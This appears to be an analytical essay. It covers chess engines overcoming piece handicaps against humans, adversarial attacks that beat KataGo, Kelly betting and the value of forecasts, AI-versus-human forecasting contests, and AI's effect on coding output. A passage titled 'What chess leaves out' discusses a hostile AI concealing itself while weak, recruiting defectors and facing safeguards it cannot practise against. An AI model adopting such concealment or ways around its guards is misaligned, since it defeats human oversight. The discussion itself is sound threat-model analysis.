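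Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, had an hour for each game and narrowly won his match against Leela, which started without a knight. Kaufman reported in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Leela saved the last game from a losing endgame. After the first three games, the developers raised the number of positions Leela examined per move from 20,000 to 30,000, and it scored more than half the points from then on, though Kaufman said this could be coincidence. The day after the match, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost to Leela 8.5 to 0.5 at the same handicap with three minutes a game.

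Nakamura's results are a useful check on the others because he played at three handicaps. He planned to play three games at knight odds but played sixteen, hoping for a second win, and won only one. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, noted that this was still much better than the 4% other top-50 players had scored in 80 games. At rook odds, the larger handicap made less difference than Nakamura expected. He also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute per game.

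The strictest test took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 rook-odds games in which the humans mostly played on real boards, competed for prize money and had 90 minutes each. Their average rating was 2166, and Leela's performance rating was 2321. Lichess's accuracy score compares each move with Stockfish's choice. No human won with a score below 97%, and some lost with scores as high as 92%. An extra rook was enough to win only for players who made almost no mistakes throughout the game.

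Kaufman used these games to estimate how much extra time helps the human. Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the long games, a difference of about 600 points. The comparison is rough because the blitz opponents were much stronger. But it suggests that thinking time can matter as much to the human as several extra pawns, so a handicap in pieces means little unless we also know the time control.

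In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat another Leela bot, which gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights, over 30 blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela won more than 86% of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added a second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, then won the prize by 20 points to 14. Everyone else who played at that speed, including two other grandmasters, had a losing score. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were only a piece ahead.

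### Ordinary players

Most people who play these bots are not masters. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) sorts Lichess games by handicap, the human's rating and time control. The handicaps ranged from two missing knights to a missing queen and two missing rooks. Gillen found playing Leela similar to playing while tired. He kept making mistakes, and although no single win felt difficult, Leela usually overcame its disadvantage.

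Gillen thought the data made Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and keep playing. People are also tempted to hurry because Leela replies quickly. One reader added that he resigned early because the games were unrated and he could always get a rematch. Gillen estimated the human rating needed for an even score at each handicap, and guessed that his estimates were too high by a couple of hundred points.

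Many of his groups also contain few games, and one user who played more than a thousand caused a spike in one of the charts. The charts are therefore more reliable evidence that the handicap needed depends on rating and time than they are of any exact win rate.

Some handicaps are too large for even Leela to overcome. A reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, and once the reader had exchanged some of those pieces, he could check each of its few possible moves for danger. This result supports titotal's general conclusion, though the handicap was much larger than titotal's own games suggested a player of that strength would need.

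### Why a knight is not worth a fixed number of points

titotal quotes Kaufman on how the value of a handicap changes with the level of the players. Kaufman, rated about 2400, would break even with an 1800-rated student at knight odds, so at that level the knight offsets 600 Elo points. The table adds what each figure would mean for two equally rated players, if one of them had an extra knight and the Elo formula held.

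| Player who receives the knight | Rating gap it offsets | Implied score between equals |
|---|---|---|
| International master, about 2400 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 1800 | 600 | 97% |
| 1400 | 400 | 91% |
| 1100 | 300 | 85% |
| 900 | 200 | 76% |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 | 57% |

Kaufman's explanation is that weak players often lose pieces by accident. If two children will each give away several pieces before the game ends, starting a piece ahead makes little difference. A master seldom loses a piece for nothing, so a master who starts a knight ahead usually keeps that advantage and wins. Resources are worth more to a player with the skill to keep them, which is why titotal's father could start without a queen and still beat him when titotal was a child.

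Any estimate of how much skill it takes to make up for a missing queen must allow for this. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used a flat rate of about 200 Elo points a pawn, also taken from Kaufman, to put AlphaZero without its queen at about 1500. It predicted that a grandmaster rated 2500 would reliably crush it. But by December 2025, according to Kaufman's post on the Jerusalem games, a human needed a rating of nearly 2400 to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen. If Leela's ordinary rating is around 3500, its queen was worth about 1,100 points, not the 2,000 that the flat rate implies. The prediction may still be right for long games, where a grandmaster has time to check every exchange.

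### Has the handicap grown from one pawn to 2.4?

Scott Alexander writes in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) that when computers first beat the best humans at chess, a one-pawn handicap was enough to let humans win again, and that the handicap needed has since grown steadily to 2.4 pawns. He thinks it is too soon to say that this growth is levelling off. He cites no matches for these figures.

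Kaufman's estimates make Alexander's current figure plausible for long games against elite players. Kaufman counts the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1 and values a missing knight at the start of the game at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. In long games, he expects an even match at knight odds against a player rated about 2600, and at rook odds against one rated about 2400. Extrapolating linearly, a disadvantage of 2.4 pawns would give an even match against a player rated 2720, and 2 pawns against one rated 2800. But this extrapolation uses only two points, and Kaufman's figure for knight odds is based more on judgement than on long matches.

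In October 2025, Blass guessed in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* that the largest odds an engine could ever give top humans in long games were between two pawns and a knight. He also expected humans to improve in a rematch. He reported that members of the Leela team believed rook odds would eventually be possible.

For faster games, 2.4 pawns is far too low. Top-50 players scored only 25% at rook odds in blitz, so an even match would take more than 4 pawns. Xiong won narrowly at odds of a queen for a knight, or about 5 pawns on Kaufman's scale, and Nakamura drew a bullet match at about 8 pawns. Leela had already beaten very strong players at queen odds hundreds of times in one-minute games when Alexander mentioned that the AI model Fable seemed convinced no engine could ever do so.

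A steady trend is also doubtful. Navara and Liang's results changed because the developers had taught the engine to play from behind, and nothing suggests that its ordinary chess improved by a similar amount. Kaufman expects engines to keep improving much faster at odds chess than at ordinary chess. The size of the handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on both how well it exploits human mistakes and how close it is to perfect play.

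### Does a rating hold against every opponent?

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. The formula multiplies the scoring ratios, so if A outscores B three to one and B outscores C three to one, A should outscore C nine to one.

In rock-paper-scissors, ratings can fail completely to predict who wins. If one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors, each always beats one opponent and loses to the other. If all three play each other equally often, they get the same rating, which predicts an even result in every game even though the winner is certain.

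Go, which has much richer strategy, has a similar loop. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by playing against it repeatedly. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that are superhuman in normal play. A 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, yet human amateurs could beat the attacker, and KataGo would easily beat those amateurs.

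The attacker did not play good Go. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and it lost all those stones at once. The same trick worked on other strong Go programs, and a human expert learned to use it without help from a computer.

Retraining has not fully removed the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences: adding hand-built examples of the trick to KataGo's training, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same idea.

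KataGo's rating correctly predicts its results against opponents who are trying to play well, but not against opponents who have searched for a flaw in its play. People facing a much more capable AI system might therefore find a weakness that doesn't show in its average performance. But the people who searched for KataGo's flaws could play an unchanging copy of it as often as they liked, and few real opponents would allow that.

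The same method works against people. Leela's odds networks learned from a model of how humans play, and Gillen suggests that a future version could study one person's past games and target their typical mistakes.

### What chess leaves out

In chess both players see the whole board. Where secrets are possible, they help whichever side has something to hide. titotal thinks secret information favours the more intelligent side. One of his readers explained that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak, so people might not learn that there was a conflict until they had lost their advantage. But Gillen cites a list of disadvantages for an AI system under guard, including knowing little about the safeguards and having no chance to practise against them. Leela, by contrast, could see the full position and had played a million games by the end of 2025.

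Chess pieces also can't change sides. If they could, a knight's defection would shift the balance by six points, because one side would lose three and the other would gain three. The possibility of defection favours the side that is better at persuasion, which might be the more intelligent one, though the richer side can offer larger rewards for loyalty. A side that starts with almost nothing has the most to gain from recruitment, since it has few allies to lose.

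Developing new technology would be like inventing a chess piece that moves in a new way. titotal also counts this in favour of intelligence, and many small forces in history have won with better weapons. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues, however, that even a superintelligent inventor must obey known physics, run experiments and obtain energy and equipment. At the start of a conflict, the side with more resources owns most of the laboratories and factories. The more skilled side therefore gains most from inventions that need little equipment, such as software.

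Resources in chess mostly shrink, since players capture pieces and can gain a new one only by getting a pawn across the board. This is why exchanges help the side that is ahead. In an economy, resources can grow. Suppose one side has 1% of its rival's resources but doubles them every year, while the rival grows by 10% a year. The smaller side catches up in a little under eight years, but it would never catch up if both grew at the same rate.

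Growth therefore favours the more skilled side only if skill makes it grow faster and its rival leaves it alone for long enough. The rival might attack instead, and titotal gives the example of a missile heading for an AI's server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. He thinks a hostile AI's material disadvantage would be greatest if people caught it early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

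## What does better forecasting buy?

Forecasters can profit from better forecasts most directly by betting against a market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 50 cents, which implies a probability of 50%. A trader who knows the true probability is 55% will win more of these bets than she loses, and how fast her money grows depends on how much she stakes on each one.

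### Betting against a price

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the best stake in 1956. Let p be the true probability and q the market price. Kelly's bettor divides her entire wealth between the two outcomes, with a share p on the event happening and 1 − p on it not happening. Her wealth then changes by a factor of p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not. In the long run, no other rule makes wealth grow faster. On average, each bet raises the logarithm of her wealth by

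g = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the market's. It is zero when the price is right and positive when the price is too high or too low.

Suppose a bettor stakes 10% of her wealth on each bet, at a price of 50 cents and a true probability of 55%. Her wealth rises 10% with every win and falls 10% with every loss. The growth rate is 0.0050 per bet, so her wealth typically doubles in ln(2)/0.0050, or about 138 bets.

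| True probability, at a price of 50 cents | Share of wealth at risk | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 3,466 |
| 55% | 10% | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 34 |
| 70% | 40% | 8 |

For small edges, g is close to (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)), so doubling the edge makes money grow about four times as fast. The same edge produces faster growth when the price is near 0 or 1. If the true probability is 2% and the price is 1 cent, a bettor doubles her money in about 177 bets, although she and the market differ by only one percentage point.

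In practice the bettor doesn't know p. If she acts on a belief r, her growth rate is the relative entropy between p and q minus the relative entropy between p and r. She makes money only if her belief is closer to the truth than the market price. If the true probability is 55%, the price is 50 cents and she believes 60%, she is about as wrong as the market, and her wealth stops growing.

Near even money, the growth rate of a bettor's wealth is about twice the difference between the market's average Brier score and the bettor's, using the 0-to-1 version of the score. If the bettor's score is 0.0025 lower than the market's, the growth rate is about 0.005, as in the 55% example. A forecaster with an excellent Brier score earns nothing if the market's score is just as good.

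### When accurate traders come to own the market

If accurate traders get richer and inaccurate ones get poorer, the accurate ones might end up with all the money. Suppose two traders bet only with each other, both use Kelly's rule, and the true probability is always 55%. One believes it is 55% and the other believes it is 50%. If the accurate trader starts with 1% of the money, she will typically hold 99% of it after about 1,800 bets.

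Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined how general this result is in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assumed complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome, and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits. If all traders are equally patient, those with less accurate beliefs see their share of consumption shrink toward zero, regardless of how much risk anyone likes to take.

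A less accurate trader can still win, however, by saving more. Suppose the accurate trader spends 5% of her wealth after each bet and her rival spends 4%. The extra saving raises the logarithm of the rival's wealth relative to hers by about 0.0105 per bet, while her better beliefs lower it by only 0.0050 on average. The less accurate trader therefore ends up with almost all the wealth in the market.

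The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. Real markets are incomplete because nobody sells contracts on most future wars or inventions. In such markets, attitudes to risk affect how much people save, and traders with wrong beliefs can drive out those whose beliefs are correct.

### Limits on the winnings

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. His money doubled almost 16 times. A bettor who had a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, and who sized bets by Kelly's rule, would typically need about 540 bets to do this, which is feasible for an AI system that trades every day.

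In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports asking the developer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would have made him worth about $200 billion. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. His return was also the sixth best in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical good forecaster earns. FutureSearch, another start-up, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September 2026.

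Kelly's formula assumes that a bettor can stake any amount without changing the price. In a real market, buying pushes the price up. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents and rises by one cent for every 1,000 contracts that a trader buys, and the true probability is 60%. She should stop at 10,000 contracts, when the price reaches 60 cents. She has paid an average of 55 cents for contracts worth 60, so her expected profit is $500, and it would be the same if she had a billion dollars. If the true probability were 55%, her edge would be half as large. She would buy half as many contracts at half the average profit, for an expected profit of $125.

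Prices also move when other people have the same information. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner imagines that only one investor expects a stock market crash on Friday. He can sell on Thursday and buy the shares back cheaply after the crash. If everyone can get the forecast from an AI system, they all try to sell on Thursday, so the crash comes on Thursday. People who foresee that will sell even earlier. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder said that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets, leaving little profit for people without expensive tools.

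The number of independent bets matters too. After 138 bets with a true probability of 55%, the typical bettor has doubled her money, but about 28% of bettors are still behind. Someone who finds one such bet a month would need eleven and a half years to make 138. Ten contracts on the same election don't help much, since they will mostly win or lose together.

### What a forecast is worth to a decision-maker

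Most people use forecasts to make decisions, not to bet. The value of a forecast to them is how much it improves the result they can expect, compared with the best choice they could make without it. A forecast that wouldn't change their choice has no value to them.

Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert would lose $100,000 in a storm, and can prevent the loss by renting a roof for $20,000. She should rent the roof whenever the chance of a storm is above 20%. If storms come on 10% of days and she has no forecast, she takes the risk and loses an average of $10,000. A forecaster who always says either 5% or 15%, and is right about how often storms follow each estimate, has a better Brier score than someone who always says 10%. But both of his estimates are below 20%, so the organiser would still never rent the roof, and his forecasts would save her no money.

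A second forecaster says 2% on five days out of six and 50% on the sixth. The organiser now rents the roof one day in six, and her average cost falls to $5,000. Perfect forecasts would lower it to $2,000, so no forecaster could save her more than $8,000 a concert.

Better accuracy can make just as little difference to real decisions. One of Gardner's readers asked what he would do differently if the chance of an American civil war were 3.14% instead of 2.78%. The reader also pointed out that experts had warned of a pandemic for years before Covid, yet people attacked governments' preparations as a waste of money. A more precise probability would not have prevented that criticism.

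Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they chose one option instead of another. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told him that AI systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best humans.

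Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If a recession helps the Democrats win an election, the economy may well be bad after they win, but that doesn't mean they made it worse. We can't rerun an election to find out, so FRI is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing.

Cheap forecasts may matter more than slightly better ones. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Few people would pay $10,000 to find out whether a charity they had read about was likely to succeed. Alexander paid $8 to ask how likely it was that colds would become half as common by 2040. FutureSearch estimated 7%, Preseen 8.8% and a human expert 5% to 10%. Nobody yet knows which estimate is best.

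Someone must also think to ask the question. Gardner gives the example of asking on 1 September 2001 whether terrorists would soon attack the United States. Any reasonable forecast would have given a very low probability, but asking would have shown more awareness than most people had.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

Some events are hard to predict because small errors in measurement grow. Suppose that we measure the present state of a chaotic system with an error ε₀, and that the error doubles every τ days. After t days it is

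ε(t) = ε₀ × 2^(t/τ)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Setting ε(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the longest useful lead time:

T = τ log₂(Δ/ε₀)

Lead time T grows with the logarithm of measurement precision. Measuring ten times as precisely cuts the initial error ε₀ to a tenth and raises T by τ log₂(10), or about 3.3τ. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement adds about 6.6 days, so a millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days.

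The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends weather forecasts by less than the one before. Forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead.

Greater intelligence can still improve the model that turns measurements into forecasts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that many predictions need exponentially more measurements as they reach further ahead, and suggests that this might also apply to predictions about human societies. But it argues that even if a limit exists, that doesn't show humans are close to it.

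Human forecasters of world events differ by far more than a few days in how far ahead they can predict. Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of volunteers in the geopolitical tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied. AI Impacts quotes a finding that they were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. At separating events that happen from events that don't, they did as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Superforecasters had no secret measurements, so most of their lead of 200 days or more must have come from making better use of public information, which means ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit of what that information could predict.

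Dan Gardner, who wrote a book about superforecasters with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, estimates that they can forecast reliably a year or two ahead. He expects AI to extend that range somewhat but not greatly. If he's right, even a brilliant long-range planner would have to keep revising the plan.

### Do markets beat simple models?

Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared how well prediction markets and simple statistical models predicted American football games and film revenues. The markets had only 3% less error than the models for football and 6% less for films. Reeves has since used this result to argue that AI may not forecast much better than humans, because simple models already capture most of what anyone can predict.

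Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that the comparison makes the markets look worse than they were. The football model used each team's win-loss record and which team was at home. Its error was about 0.8 points lower than that of a model that used only home advantage, and the market's error was another 0.4 points lower. By this measure, the market's gain over the football model was half the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

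The passage Alexander quotes from the study gives these errors in points on the scoreboard, not percentage points as he writes. A typical error was about 13 points a game, and 0.4 is roughly 3% of that. To estimate what the market's advantage was worth, suppose its error was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.4. If the market's forecast made full use of the information in the model's, its errors were uncorrelated with the differences between the two forecasts, so we can subtract the squared errors: 13.4² − 13.0² = 10.6. The square root is about 3.2, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 3.2 points a game.

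In an evenly matched game, a difference of 3.2 points changes the chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. A gambler who used the market's forecasts to bet at the simple model's prices would therefore have doubled her money in roughly 35 games. An improvement of 3%, which is small to a spectator, could make a gambler a lot of money if she found someone willing to accept the bets.

Sport is also unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams even. Alexander compares the Brier scores of good forecasts with those of someone who always says 50%. In the football study the difference was about 0.04, but for Metaculus, a forecasting website that asks mostly about world events, it was 0.13. Some of the larger difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, where improving on 50% takes little skill.

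Goel, Reeves and colleagues anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams, which made up 37% of their data. The market's error in those games was 13.0 points, still only slightly lower than the simple model's 13.5. Alexander was not fully convinced, and evidence from football and films can't establish how predictable a war is.

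### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander also guessed how good forecasting could become. He used a scale based on Metaculus results, on which an average person scores about 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. His three "anchors" are assumptions about how far AI might surpass the best humans.

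| AI surpasses the best humans by as much as | Highest score | Average confidence in events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Markets surpassed simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety surpassed ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines surpassed human champions | 85 | 62% |

The last column gives the average probability that such an AI would assign to an event that will happen, assuming the market price is 50%. This average is not the true probability in Kelly's formula, and an average of 54% can come from much larger disagreements with the market. For example, a forecaster who says 64% for half of the questions and 36% for the rest, and is right about the odds, gives an average of 54% to the events that happen.

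All three anchors are weak. The football errors were measured in points on the scoreboard, which don't convert directly into Brier scores. Samotsvety's rating relies on its own track record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement. The chess anchor depends on his doubtful figure of 2.4 pawns for the handicap that engines can overcome. Even if all three were sound, the size of past improvements wouldn't show where the limit is.

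Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He finds even the lowest anchor exciting, because he usually knows roughly how likely an event is and consults a market to decide between, say, 55% and 75%.

### Have AI forecasters passed the best humans?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think chance makes much of the error unavoidable and humans already perform close to the limit. Their prediction is narrower than Chollet's conjecture about intelligence in general. They admit that it needs to be more precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as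 poor calibration.

Metaculus runs the most direct test, a contest between a team of its ten best-performing bots and a team of ten professional human forecasters, the Pros. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
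| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These scores can be converted into betting returns. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then takes the logarithm and multiplies by 100. If the Pros bet by Kelly's rule at prices set by the bots, the logarithm of their wealth would change by the same amount with the sign reversed, divided by 100. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −14.8 on such questions in the second quarter of 2025, so the Pros would have doubled their money about every five questions. In spring 2026 the bots scored −2.51, and doubling would have taken about 28 questions.

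The best individual forecasters were still Pros. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four did so in summer. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

An AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, on 5 September 2026. Other AIs finished second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If forecasting this good costs so little to develop, it may not stay scarce for long.

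Winning a forecasting tournament is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most accurate forecasters never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

Near-perfect forecasters all give similar answers and get similar scores, while less accurate forecasters' scores vary more, and a few score better by luck. Suppose 100 events each have a true probability of 50%, and forecasts are scored by adding up the squared errors, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% for each event scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 30 people do this, at least one of them will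 almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

When Aldous made all the forecasters in his model less accurate, the better ones became more likely to win, though still less likely than one might expect. He also assumed that forecasters make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together, so a weaker forecaster is less likely to win by luck. Skill does show over hundreds of questions. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

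The Cup also rewards people for answering many questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a basic Metaculus bot ranked 33rd among 1,130 humans in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, in the bottom half.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported early Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters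 on questions taken from prediction markets.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and that FRI extrapolates from those results. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although experiments have shown that teams are more accurate. FRI acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

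Another objection is that a forecaster who copies market prices gets a good Brier score, but by Kelly's formula earns nothing. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites FRI's own finding that when the AI model GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, the analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they received. After allowing for the number of tests, none was reliably better than the prices. Nor was the superforecasters' median forecast, though it came close.

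Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objections to ForecastBench are reasonable. They don't apply to the Metaculus contest, where the Pros answer the same questions as the bots. *Not So Fast* also says that the Pros had led AI models "by a large margin" in every Metaculus contest, but that had already stopped being true in spring 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because a tie is not a meaningful lead for AI. But the bots closed almost all of the gap in about a year, and we would also see a tie if they were on their way past the Pros. The Metaculus questions are only a rough test, since they include Tesla's car deliveries and company share sales as well as elections and wars, and they all resolve within months. Bots could also improve in ordinary ways. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with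 Preseen, notes that they still can't read some web pages that people can. If their scores stay near zero while such faults are fixed, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much stronger.

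## What does superhuman coding skill add to output and revenue?

A forecaster can bet on her own forecasts, but a programmer's code earns nothing until other people accept it, release it and use it. A gain in coding skill passes through several stages before it becomes revenue:

benchmark score → code written → code merged → product released → product used → revenue

At the first stage, the best AI models already outperform nearly everyone. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Newer models can do much longer tasks. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the leader on the Epoch index. According to a METR report quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 solves "a clear majority" of an internal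 set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part takes. Suppose a part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster. A job that used to take 1 unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

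S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 40% of the work, making it ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.6 times faster, or 1/(0.6 + 0.04). Even instant coding would make the job only about 1.7 times faster, or 1/0.6. The shares in this table are illustrative.

| Work that AI speeds up | Share of total time | Whole job, if that work is ten times faster | Whole job, if that work is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
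| Coding | 40% | 1.6 times faster | 1.7 times faster |
| Coding and testing | 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| Coding, testing and review | 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |

The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before. Suppose coding, which took 40% of the time, becomes ten times faster, but review, which took 20%, now takes 50% longer because the code is harder to check. The new total is 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.74 of the original time, so the whole job is only 1.35 times faster.

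### From written code to merged code

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can review before merging them into the product. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found signs of an AI agent in 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled up to late September 2026.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools. They estimated what would have happened without that change by looking at developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

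The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which removes everything that affected all developers in the same month, is that AI increased output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods misclassify some of AI's growing effect as a general trend.

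Human reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, doubling each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss many defects. Spending per pull request on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose more than tenfold, to about $19.

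The company had modern tools, no spending limits and enthusiastic managers, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Even there, the gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task, and experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the experiment was missing some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

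People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025. METR's trial measured a slowdown at around that time, although with different people and tasks.

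### From merged code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

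| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

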